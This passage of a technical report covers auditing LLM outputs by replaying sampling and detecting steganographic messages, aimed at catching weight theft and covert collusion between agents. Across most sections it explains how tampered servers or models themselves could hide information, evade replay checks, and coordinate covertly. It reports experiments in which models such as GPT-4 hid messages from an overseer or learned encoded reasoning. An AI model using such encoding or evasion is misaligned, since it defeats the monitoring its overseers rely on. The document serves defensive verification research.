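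For Llama, it made little difference whether the server used the same type of GPU as the auditor. This suggests that most of its mismatches came from something present in every comparison, such as the difference between generating text token by token and processing it in one pass.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, varied much more between setups. In these tests, the auditor ran the serving program vLLM on one H200 GPU. The table compares honest servers with one that used 4-bit weights. The table's margins exclude tokens that the auditor's filters removed.

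| Server | Exact match | 99th percentile margin | 99.9th percentile margin | Tokens removed by the auditor's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| One H200, vLLM, 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

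The honest Hugging Face server had larger margins at both percentiles than the server with 4-bit weights, and a slightly larger average margin (0.06 compared with 0.05). An auditor who had calibrated only on vLLM could easily have mistaken it for a server with a degraded model. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face server out of their main honest baseline because they considered the difference too large to count as ordinary noise. They add that users have to decide for themselves which implementations to accept.

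The same calculation as for Llama gives an average gap error of about 0.01 on the matching H200 and 0.35 on the single A100. The A100 figure probably doesn't describe a typical position, since a few large changes, which a switch of experts could cause, would produce the same average. But Karvonen and colleagues could not determine whether the model's architecture or the serving software was responsible, and four A100s oddly matched the auditor more closely than one did.

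The spread limits what replay can detect. With identical hardware and software, the ordinary margin score detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on this model within a few thousand tokens. It could not do this reliably once the honest baseline included several vLLM setups. After Karvonen and colleagues added the Hugging Face runs, the score also had difficulty detecting an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's intermediate attention results at reduced precision. Replay could still detect 4-bit weights and wrong seeds with any of these baselines.

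Some honest mismatches come from the filters rather than from near-ties. In the four-token example, A, B and C have a combined probability of exactly 0.95. With a top-p of 0.95, a server that computed this sum as 0.9499 would keep D, while an auditor who computed it as 0.9501 would remove D. The server would then send D about 5% of the time, and each time the auditor would give an honest token an infinite margin. A single impossible token is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but a high rate of them is stronger evidence.

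Longer prompts might make errors worse because the model has more numbers to add up. Rinberg and colleagues tested three models on prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, generating up to 500 tokens for each of 100 prompts. Detection became slightly worse as the prompts grew. They measured the trade-off between false alarms and the amount a sender could hide, not the mismatch rate at each length. Many current systems also accept much longer prompts than those tested.

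### Deterministic serving

One remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order regardless of what else it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting three kinds of kernel, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that they give the same result for a request however many others are in the batch.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster for a small one. This made multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones, is harder because its sums grow with the text. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and use a different number of groups when the load changes. The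 batch-invariant version fixes the size of each group, giving three groups of 256 and one of 232 at any load. The kernels also have to treat stored and newly processed tokens alike, so that generating a text and rereading it in one pass give the same numbers, which an auditor needs for an exact replay.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the slowdown for SGLang, another serving program. In deterministic mode, processing took 34% longer on average with SGLang's two fastest attention methods, and 25% to 45% longer in most tests. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%.

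Both sets of timings are from September 2025, so newer kernels may be faster. But any slowdown would affect every request, even though the auditor might replay only a small sample. At a 34% slowdown, a provider needs about a third more GPUs to serve the same traffic.

Early versions of SGLang's deterministic mode also did not support mixture-of-experts models, and they could split a model across at most two GPUs without further changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) addresses the second limit by using a tree structure to fix the order of addition within and between GPUs, so results are identical however many GPUs share the model. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers made a serving program and a separate training program agree exactly by checking every kernel call in the forward pass. An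 auditor could use the same approach to run different software from the server's, but someone would have to keep the two programs aligned through every update.

Batch-invariant kernels alone do not make different types of GPU produce the same results. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real providers use several types of GPU and customised software.

### Recomputing the original rounding

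*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* proposes that the auditor instead let the server run at full speed, without deterministic settings, and reproduce its rounding errors afterwards. Like Thinking Machines Lab, the paper observes that serving programs give identical results when everything affecting the computation is identical. An auditor with the right information about the original run can therefore recreate it bit for bit, but only if the server's software avoids atomic adds.

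The necessary information must include everything that affects the order of addition. In practice, this probably means the size and composition of each batch, how the server divided long prompts, and its software versions, as well as the seed and the text. The batch information can also help detect unreported computation, which the paper warns a server could hide in extra batch elements.

The auditor doesn't need the same hardware, since the paper's software simulation covers several NVIDIA GPUs. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) goes further in one respect by letting an ordinary processor repeat an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly.

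Exact recomputation takes extra work even if it does not slow the server. The provider has to record more about each request, and the auditor probably has to repeat the server's token-by-token steps rather than process the text in one faster pass, because the two methods round differently. Ordinary processors are also much slower than GPUs at this work. Exact recomputation therefore looks better suited to a small random sample, or to texts that an ordinary replay has already flagged, than to all of a provider's traffic. For those texts the benefit is large, since a sender who deliberately picked the runner-up in a near-tie could no longer pass the mismatch off as rounding.

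### Sampler features that the auditor has to copy

Providers add features to the sampler to make it faster or to control its output. An auditor who leaves one out will replay the wrong procedure, so the replay can disagree with an honest provider even without any rounding differences.

Speculative decoding is the most difficult of these. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which typically makes generation about two to three times as fast. In one common version, the server accepts a proposed token with probability

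$$\min\left(1, \frac{q_i}{r_i}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the main model's probability for the token and $r_i$ is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws another from the probabilities that the draft model underestimated, in proportion to $\max(q_i - r_i, 0)$.

Suppose the draft model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, while the main model gives the usual 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The server accepts B, C and D whenever the draft model proposes them, but it accepts A only 71% of the time. It therefore rejects 20% of all proposals and replaces them with B 50% of the time, C 35% and D 15%. The final probabilities are exactly those of the main model.

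A score based on probabilities therefore shows nothing unusual. But the server used its random numbers to propose and accept tokens rather than to make one ordinary draw, so an ordinary replay would fail about as often as one with the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but did not test, a method in which the server records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or the extra token that the main model adds when it accepts every proposal. The auditor would then run both models and repeat the corresponding draw.

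Other versions need different checks. If the server accepts a proposed token only when it equals the main model's seeded draw, the output is the same as without the draft model, so an ordinary replay should work. Some versions accept any token to which the main model gives a high enough probability. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this rule can leave more room for hidden information, because several tokens may be acceptable at one position.

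Constrained output needs a simpler correction. When a program expects data in a fixed format, it may have the server block every token that would break that format. If the format forbids B, the winner in the earlier Gumbel-max example, an honest server sends the runner-up, A. An auditor who doesn't apply the same rule sees a mismatch with a margin of 0.39. The auditor therefore needs the format rules and has to apply them at the same stage as the server.

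Watermarks also change the logits or the random draw, often with a secret key. Rinberg and colleagues say their check is compatible with watermarking, but the auditor's server has to reproduce the watermark, using the same private key if there is one. Otherwise, the provider's watermark would look like tampering.

Finally, the auditor's random-number generator has to stay in step with the server's. Some servers, such as Ollama, skip the random draw when top-p leaves only one possible token. If the auditor draws a number there anyway, it checks every later token against the wrong number, and the rest of an honest answer looks as if it came from another seed. A rounding error could cause the same failure by changing whether top-p leaves one token or two. Samplers that compute each random number from the seed and the token's position avoid this, because skipping one draw doesn't affect later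 ones.

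## What must the auditor control for a replay to count as evidence?

A replay compares a text with the seed, model and context in the auditor's records. If the sender can influence those records, a text can match perfectly and still carry a message. The auditor therefore has to control how the records are created, which texts are checked, and which machine replays them.

### Who chooses the seed

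A tampered server that can pick the seed for each answer can hide a message in answers that all replay correctly. It uses the seed to choose one answer from many, and a receiver who knows what the choices mean can read the message. Rinberg and colleagues warn that when the server picks the seed, many ways of smuggling out data look the same as ordinary randomness.

A server that can't choose its seed can gain similar freedom by discarding an answer and requesting another seed. A choice among $N$ answers conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so one retry allows 1 bit per message and 1,023 retries allow 10. In one of Rinberg and colleagues' examples, a data centre sends 1 terabyte of text a day in messages averaging 2 kilobytes, or about 500 million messages. At 1 bit per message, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take about 44 years. Leaking a 128-bit key would take 128 messages, which this data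 centre sends in a fraction of a second. Limiting retries therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a short secret.

The trusted generator that Rinberg and colleagues require also has to tie each seed to one request. Otherwise, a server holding 1,000 honest seeds could decide which request gets which. They also limit and log retries. The sampling settings have to stay fixed for the session, because a sender who could change the temperature after seeing the seed could also use it to choose among answers. One response they suggest is for the auditor to hold back any answer that fails its check and for the server to generate it again. If the second attempt uses a new seed, a server can fail on purpose to get another draw.

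An accomplice who can compute the draws from a seed can work out beforehand which combinations of seed and prompt leave the most room for a message. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend a seed too long to search exhaustively and a secret key $K$ in the hash function that turns it into draws. A stricter version also includes the text so far:

$$r_t = H(K, s, x_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the randomness for position $t$, $s$ is the seed, and $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and all earlier tokens. Changing one token changes every later draw, so the server can't compute later draws without trying out actual texts, which a compromised server that holds the key can still do. In the strictest version, the key stays on a separate trusted machine, and the server has to commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next. The hashing takes little time compared with running the model, but the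 server depends on another machine for every token. The auditor, who has the key and the finished text, can still compute all the draws at once.

Whether customers should be able to set seeds depends on who is under suspicion. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about this, since they let outside attackers set the seeds in their threat model but forbid it in their appendix on trust assumptions. An accomplice without the weights can't reveal them just by choosing a seed, but choosing one helps the accomplice search for favourable prompts. Karvonen and colleagues want customers to be able to set seeds because, in their scenario, the customer is the auditor and the provider is the suspect.

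### Simmons's subliminal channel

Simmons described a similar problem in the 1984 paper that introduced the prisoners and the warden. Many digital signature schemes use a random number, so a sender can produce many valid signatures for the same message. The warden can confirm that a signature is valid, but can't tell why the sender picked it. The sender can therefore hide information in the choice, which Simmons called a subliminal channel. Cryptographers can close such a channel by using signatures that have only one valid form, or by making the other party contribute to the random number, so that the sender no longer has a free choice.

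*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared random number of this kind in a design for monitoring a data centre's network traffic. The operator and the inspector each supply a device. Each device commits to a number, for instance by publishing a hash that fixes the number without disclosing it, before either reveals its own. The devices then combine the two numbers, and the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the two was random. They prepare the combined numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so the operator can't match favourable numbers to particular packets.

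Cankaya and colleagues use the numbers to overwrite free fields in packet headers, but the same protocol could supply sampling seeds. Either party could still spoil a draw by refusing to reveal its number, so the auditor has to count refusals as retries.

### What the log has to contain

The log has to record everything the replay uses for every answer. If part of the context is missing, honest texts fail. A sender who can fill in the context afterwards can look for one that makes an altered text seem likely, so the altered text may pass.

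*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) presents a protocol for workflows with several AI stages. The protocol assumes that whoever records a stage chooses the metric, threshold and context before seeing the output, but the paper acknowledges that nothing enforces this. The recorder could choose them afterwards, or describe one run in two different ways. Enforcement would require a signed commitment, made in advance by whoever requested or dispatched the work.

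The log also has to contain the text that left the data centre. A server that writes its own log could record the model's real output and send users something else, and every replay would still pass. Rinberg and colleagues therefore put the logging at the gateway between the server and its users, and block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a recorded request.

One proposal for exposing later changes to the records is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records into one short value. Altering any record changes that value. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen, so an attacker would have to alter those too. A second tree covers the model's files, so no one can replace the reference weights unnoticed.

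Complete logs contain users' private conversations, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists storing user data as a confidentiality concern. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping the text and giving an outside inspector only hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. For a provider's internal checks, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely only when a count exceeds a set limit.

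### The replay machine and side channels

An attacker who controls the replay machine can make every text pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running simple, closely monitored code on trusted hardware, or having independent teams run several machines. The replay machine can be slow, because no user is waiting for it, and it can run an older copy of the software from before the attacker got in. The machine holds the weights, so it is also a target, but it needs to send out little more than a verdict. The provider can therefore block almost all its other outgoing traffic.

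A replay checks only the tokens, so it misses a message carried by anything else. A server could vary the delays between tokens, the order of packets, or the point at which an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues' device holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. If the server can still vary the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, it can convey up to 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. It could convey much more by varying the order in which packets from different conversations leave. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing both the order and the number of packets per connection.

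Faked breakdowns are harder to rule out, because real hardware fails too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors has about 96 failures a day. If each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, each stopping point can convey about 13 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. That is negligible for stealing weights but enough to leak several 128-bit keys. An inspector can look for suspicious failure rates, or have the monitoring device inject false failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones.

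### How many messages to check

An auditor who replays only some of the messages has to choose them at random and keep the choice secret, because a sender who could predict the choice would alter only the other messages. The auditor also has to choose after the log is complete, or the sender could still adjust what it records.

If the sender alters a share $p$ of all messages and the auditor picks $n$ at random, the chance of including at least one altered message is

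$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The first two rows of the table come from Rinberg and colleagues, and the third from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Share of messages altered | Goal | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% chance of including at least one | 460 |
| 1% | 99% chance of including at least 100 | 12,460 |
| 0.1% | 96% chance of including at least one | 3,200 |

These numbers hardly depend on total traffic, so a large provider needs about as many checks as a small one. Rinberg and colleagues compare the approach to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which inmates can't tell when the guard is watching. The approach deters a thief who needs many messages but does little against a sender who needs only one, because a single altered message among 500 million has a 0.0025% chance of being checked if 12,460 messages are checked.

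The replay may also miss an altered message that the auditor checks. If it flags only 10% of altered messages, the auditor needs about 4,600 checks, instead of 460, for a 99% chance of flagging at least one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, those checks also produce about 46 false alarms, compared with four or five correct ones. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and suggest starting with measures such as limiting the user's output or isolating the machine.

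### Pooling messages

A server can alter so few tokens that no single message stands out. Suppose it changes one token in each of 1,000 messages of 500 tokens, and honest replays mismatch at 0.7% of positions, about the rate for Llama 3.1 8B. Each message then averages about 4.5 mismatches instead of 3.5, which is well within normal variation. The 1,000 messages together have about 4,500 instead of 3,500, an excess of about 17 standard deviations if honest mismatches are independent.

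The auditor has to pool the right messages. If the altered messages all go to one customer but come from 1,000 busy machines, the auditor can see the excess by pooling messages by customer, but not by machine. If one machine alters a single message for each of 1,000 busy customers, the auditor has to pool by machine instead. For colluding agents, the auditor can pool all the messages from one agent or all those between a particular pair.

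Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no single rule works for every sender, because a sender might use all the tokens in one user's conversation or only the first token in each of many conversations. They recommend verifying customers' identities, partly because a customer can spread messages over several accounts.

Pooling doesn't remove honest differences between machines. If one machine's honest mismatch rate is 0.8% instead of 0.7%, the same 500,000 tokens contain 500 extra mismatches, half as many as the sender caused. The auditor therefore needs a baseline for each type of machine.

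If the auditor flags a message for a single suspicious token, longer honest messages are more likely to be flagged. If one honest token in 10,000 looks suspicious, this rule flags 5% of honest messages with 500 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. To flag only 1% of the longer honest messages, the auditor would need a threshold that only one honest token in a million fails. It is usually better to compare the number of suspicious tokens with the number expected in an honest message of that length.

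### Who can run the check

A provider can check its own traffic because it has the weights and the context and can record the seeds. This works for a provider that wants to catch an intruder on its servers, but customers who distrust the provider have only its own report of the result.

If the weights are public, customers can replay answers themselves, but at ordinary temperatures they also need the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues note that the core of this procedure is usually a few dozen lines of code. They recommend that providers of open models adopt a common version, such as the one in vLLM, which accepts a seed with each request.

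Without seeds, outsiders can replay these models only at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could behave correctly at that setting and cheat at all others. Replay at temperature zero is even less useful for finding hidden messages, because a sender has almost no choice of tokens at that setting.

Outsiders cannot replay a closed model, even if the service accepts a seed. Rinberg and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly but could compare the answers only with one another, because without the weights they couldn't compute which tokens the sampler should have picked.

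In a post about their work, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic, where one of them works, has adopted upload limits to prevent theft of model weights. These limits cap how much data can leave but do not check how the server chose its tokens. In their paper, Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings". The acknowledgement names no provider, so it is weak evidence of routine use.

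### Agents at different providers

If two agents run on closed models at different providers, each provider can replay its own agent's messages, because the recorded context includes what the other agent sent, but it can't replay the other agent's messages. An investigator who suspects both agents therefore needs both providers to cooperate. Each has to share at least its verdict and a hash of the text its agent sent, so the investigator can confirm that the other agent received the same text. If an agent's operator runs an open model on its own hardware, the operator controls the seed, the sampler and the log, so a matching replay proves very little.

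Even when both providers are honest, an agent's operator can request several answers and forward only one. Every answer replays correctly, but the operator's choice among them can carry a message, just as a server's retries can. The first provider's log records all the requests but not which answer the operator forwarded, and the second provider's log records only the answer that arrived. An auditor has to compare the two logs to detect the selection, which may still be innocent, since developers often generate several answers and keep the best.

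The protocol in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* links each stage's record to the previous stage's record. These links could help an auditor trace a forwarded answer, but the protocol assumes that each record describes the run it is supposed to describe.

### Bounding unexplained information

An outsider might be able to check a closed model without seeing its weights. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, is meant for agreements on AI computing where neither party trusts the other's hardware. All traffic from the operator's computers passes through the inspector's equipment, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The inspector periodically picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

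The better the permitted computation predicts each token, the less room there is for the token to carry results of undeclared work. One natural measure of this room is the token's surprisal under that computation, given the seed. If the replay gives the token a 99% chance, the surprisal is only about 0.01 bits, but if it gives the token a 1% chance, the surprisal is about 6.6 bits. The inspector doesn't have to prove that a message is present, because all surprisal counts towards the limit, including any caused by ordinary numerical noise.

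The proposal describes three ways to protect both parties' secrets. The operator could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could repeat it inside one that the operator controls. If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, the operator could instead supply one to show that the computation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proposal also discusses possible attacks and outlines a plan for a prototype.

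Cankaya and colleagues describe similar recording equipment in more detail. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each party can watch the other's devices without interfering, and neither has to trust a processor that the other built. The inspector receives only hashes and can later demand that the operator produce the matching text for replay in a secure facility. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design but expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They estimate that hidden messages in the model's output would remain by far the largest leak until replays become more exact.

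## What if the model itself does the encoding?

A replay shows whether the sampler followed the model's probabilities, but not why the model assigned them. If training, instructions or reasoning lead a model to favour words that carry a message, an ordinary sampler will usually pick those words, and the replay will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their scheme as "intended behavior", a term that covers whatever the unaltered model produces, whether or not its developers wanted it.

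### A private bit and two synonyms

Suppose an agent's context contains a private bit, a 0 or a 1, with an instruction to keep it confidential. At some position in its answer, "big" and "large" would both fit. If the bit is 1, the model gives "big" a probability of 99% and "large" 1%. If the bit is 0, the probabilities are reversed. Without the bit in its context, the model gives each word 50%. The table shows how surprising "big" looks when the bit is 1.

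| Context used for scoring | Probability of "big" | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's full context | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| The private bit removed | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The private bit changed to 0 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

An auditor who uses the full context sees an almost certain word, at a position with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. But a receiver who knows the model's habit learns nearly the whole bit:

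$$I(B;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid B) = 1 - 0.08 = 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

Here $B$ is the private bit and $X$ is the word. $H(X)$ is 1 bit because someone who doesn't know $B$ expects each word half the time. The auditor calculates $H(X \mid B)$ instead, because the auditor's context includes $B$. Adding up the entropy at each position therefore badly underestimates how much the model can convey, although the sum is still an upper bound on how much a tampered sampler can hide while matching the model's probabilities.

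A lower temperature makes the message more reliable. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "big" rises to 99.99%, and at temperature zero the word is certain and conveys the full bit. Capping the temperature therefore limits how much a tampered sampler can encode, but it doesn't stop a model from encoding a message in its own token probabilities.

### Comparing two contexts

Since the log contains the agent's context, the auditor can start by reading it. An instruction to hide something, or a tool call that returned a ready-made coded sentence, would be in plain view. If the auditor finds only a secret and no sign of a code, another pass of the model can test whether the wording depends on that secret. The auditor scores the same text under the original context $c$ and under an altered context $c'$, and adds up the differences:

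$$L = \sum_t \log_2 \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid c', x_{<t})}$$

In the example, removing the bit gives 0.99 bits of evidence when the agent writes the expected word. The other word, which it writes one time in 100, gives −5.6 bits, so the average is 0.92 bits. Changing the bit to 0 instead gives 6.6 bits for the expected word and 6.5 on average. If ten private bits each determine one synonym, removing all of them gives about 9.2 bits on average, so the text is typically several hundred times as probable with the secret as without it.

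The auditor doesn't have to know the code, because the model's probabilities already reflect it, but does have to know which part of the context to change. If the private bits are random, "big" and "large" each appear about half the time in no particular order, as the model would predict without the secret in its context. The text therefore looks ordinary under either context, and only comparing the probabilities under both shows that its wording follows the secret.

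With a complete log, an auditor could remove each passage in turn and rerun the model, but a context of 1,000 passages would need 1,000 extra runs for every answer. The search would still miss a secret that appears in two places, because removing one copy leaves the other. It could also miss a conclusion that the agent drew from the context as a whole, such as that someone is watching it, because no single passage contains that conclusion.

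The auditor may also suspect a secret that isn't in the log, and try adding candidate secrets to the context. Trying more candidates makes a chance match more likely. If the agent wrote the text without any of these secrets, the probability that a given candidate scores $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$. With 1,000 candidates, the auditor needs about 10 extra bits, or about 11 more encoded words, to keep the same false-alarm rate. A random 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try.

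Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, describe a related measure of how much an ideal reader could learn. If there are $K$ equally likely secrets $s$, and $q(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender writes message $m$ when the secret is $s$, then

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m \max_s q(m \mid s)$$

is the best possible accuracy for a reader who knows the sender's probabilities and gets one guess. For the two synonyms, $V$ is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An auditor with the weights could estimate $V$ by running the sender with each secret, without finding the intended receiver. But $V$ covers a whole message, and long messages have too many possible wordings to list, so the auditor would have to work from samples.

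### Innocent differences

A shift in probability shows that the wording depends on the altered passage, but an agent is usually supposed to use its context. A note that a customer is a lawyer may lead the agent to write more formally, and a patient's diagnosis should change the advice. Suppose that such a note adds an average of 0.02 bits of evidence per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, that adds up to 20 bits, as much as about 22 encoded synonyms. A longer answer doesn't make it easier to tell the two apart, because the evidence from ordinary use of context grows along with any evidence of an encoded message.

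The auditor can exclude some innocent explanations by replacing a secret password with another of the same length instead of removing it. An agent that knows a password may write more cautiously than one that doesn't, but it has no good reason to choose different synonyms for different random passwords. This doesn't work when the secret is a diagnosis, because an honest answer should differ between two diagnoses.

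Even if the model's token choices depend on the password, the comparison doesn't show that the model intended to communicate it. The model might respond to some detail of the password without any tendency to communicate it, and perhaps no receiver could read the result. The dependence still matters to an auditor who only wants to keep the password confidential, because somebody might learn to infer something about the password from the tokens. For an auditor trying to show that two agents are colluding, the dependence is only a reason to investigate.

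### Scoring under a trusted model

If the model learned to do the encoding in training, the context may contain nothing to remove. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* distinguishes local knowledge, which is in an agent's context, from global knowledge, which is in its weights. Motwani and colleagues point out that the weights represent facts only implicitly, so a monitor can't simply list the facts they contain, even with full access to them.

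The auditor can instead keep the context fixed and score the text under an earlier version of the model. If that version gives each synonym a 50% probability even with the private bit in its context, the expected word again provides 0.99 bits of evidence. This works only if the earlier version doesn't encode the bit in the same way. It also produces many false alarms, because developers train a model to change its output. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning nearly halved the entropy of Llama's stories, a far larger change than a sparse message would cause.

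Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object to any method that needs a reference distribution of innocent reasoning. To build one, the auditor would have to know which of the model's texts are innocent, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Taking the reference from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. Anwar and colleagues add that comparing log probabilities between models is brittle and sensitive to style.

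A malicious developer could also keep the change small. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) tests fine-tuned models that hide one bit per output token, and argues from mathematical bounds that models could hide much more while perplexity and relative entropy stay within the normal range for fine-tuning. The paper proposes using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Probes recovered the secrets much more accurately from the final layers of the malicious models than from those of the original models. This method is harder to use when the auditor doesn't know what the secret is, because a probe needs examples of what to look for.

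### Testing who can use the text

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a text helps its readers do. The auditor gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability, called the Sentinel, that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the text. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the gains in accuracy from reading it, the normalised steganographic gap is

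$$\tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

The gap is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits. The gap could in principle reveal a message that leaves the text's distribution unchanged, because the auditor examines the receiver's decisions instead of the words.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to track coin flips using code words. The model's accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when it could read its own reasoning. A Sentinel given half the code words gained 37 points from the same reasoning, a gap of 0.29 as a fraction of the model's gain. For a Sentinel given none of them, the gap was 0.92.

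In another case, the summary of a loan application revealed the applicant's nationality through its tone. The Sentinel could read the tone at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap. Comparing the two contexts should detect this, because changing the nationality changes the wording, but it wouldn't show whether the signal was hidden from other readers.

The result depends on choosing a suitable Sentinel. In a test with partly enciphered reasoning, a weaker Sentinel sometimes gained more than the receiver because it had more to learn, which made the gap negative. The auditor also has to choose a task that the hidden information helps with, and the effect has to show up during the test, so an agent that stores a message for use next week would pass. If the suspected receiver is a person or belongs to another company, the auditor may not be able to run the test.

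According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading AI company that has publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic trains one copy of a base model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of it. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have contained encoded information that the paraphrase removed, or the paraphrase may have dropped legitimate reasoning steps. Equal results don't rule out a code, because some codes survive paraphrasing and the base model may fail to learn others.

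### Instructed and trained encoding

In the following experiments, the researchers left the sampler alone and had the models choose their own words, so a replay with the full context and seed should match apart from benign nondeterminism. Karvonen and colleagues tested random picks from the top tokens, and Dimgba and Williams tested rank encoding. Both methods altered token selection outside the model, so the detection rates from those experiments don't apply here.

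Motwani and colleagues reported the earliest systematic measurements in 2024. GPT-4 coordinated through hidden messages without the overseer noticing in about 26% of trials. Without any discussion, it agreed with a copy of itself on a simple code about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. The researchers concluded that models of the time lacked advanced steganographic abilities and that monitoring would probably contain the risk, but they warned that these abilities were improving quickly.

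*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* tests three lighter models from later generations. Each wrote 400 answers under each of six encoding rules, for 7,200 texts in total. A program searched the texts for the messages, independently of the model that tried to decode them, and found 168 messages the decoder had missed. It also recovered messages from 706 texts through patterns the rules had not explicitly specified. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 675 of these, 28% of its texts, compared with 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. None of 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages matched, so these recoveries are unlikely to be due to chance.

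These results make it hard to judge how much a model has hidden by testing how much another model can read. On 158 identical texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude one. A recovered message also may not match the one in the text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message 44 times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so in the first test it was probably correcting a slightly damaged word to a more plausible one. The program can also miss messages, because it finds only the patterns that someone has written it to look for.

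A model can also hide a message in its own reasoning and read it back later. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes this steganographic reasoning from steganographic messaging, in which the model hides values it already has. In steganographic reasoning, the model has to compute new values step by step and use the hidden ones as notes, while the visible text appears to be about something else.

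Schulz and colleagues tested eight leading models. When given a code and a few examples, several could hide values accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Essentially none could reason covertly with codes meant for any text. They typically got the first few steps right, then did no better than chance. The tests were run at temperature zero, where a sampler has almost no choice of tokens, so the messages must have come from the models' own probabilities.

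Training widened the gap between messaging and hidden reasoning. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned messaging almost perfectly in about 100 steps. It reached only 69% on hidden reasoning after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Training directly on correct examples sometimes worked for hidden reasoning, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as it did for messaging.

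Hidden reasoning was much easier in a task with many arbitrary choices. The model had to try different ways of packing weighted items, and could use its choice of items as notes. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems this way, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything first. A larger Qwen model learned to do this when the researchers rewarded only the final answer. Schulz and colleagues point out that real agents make many similar choices, such as how to name variables in code. They also note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

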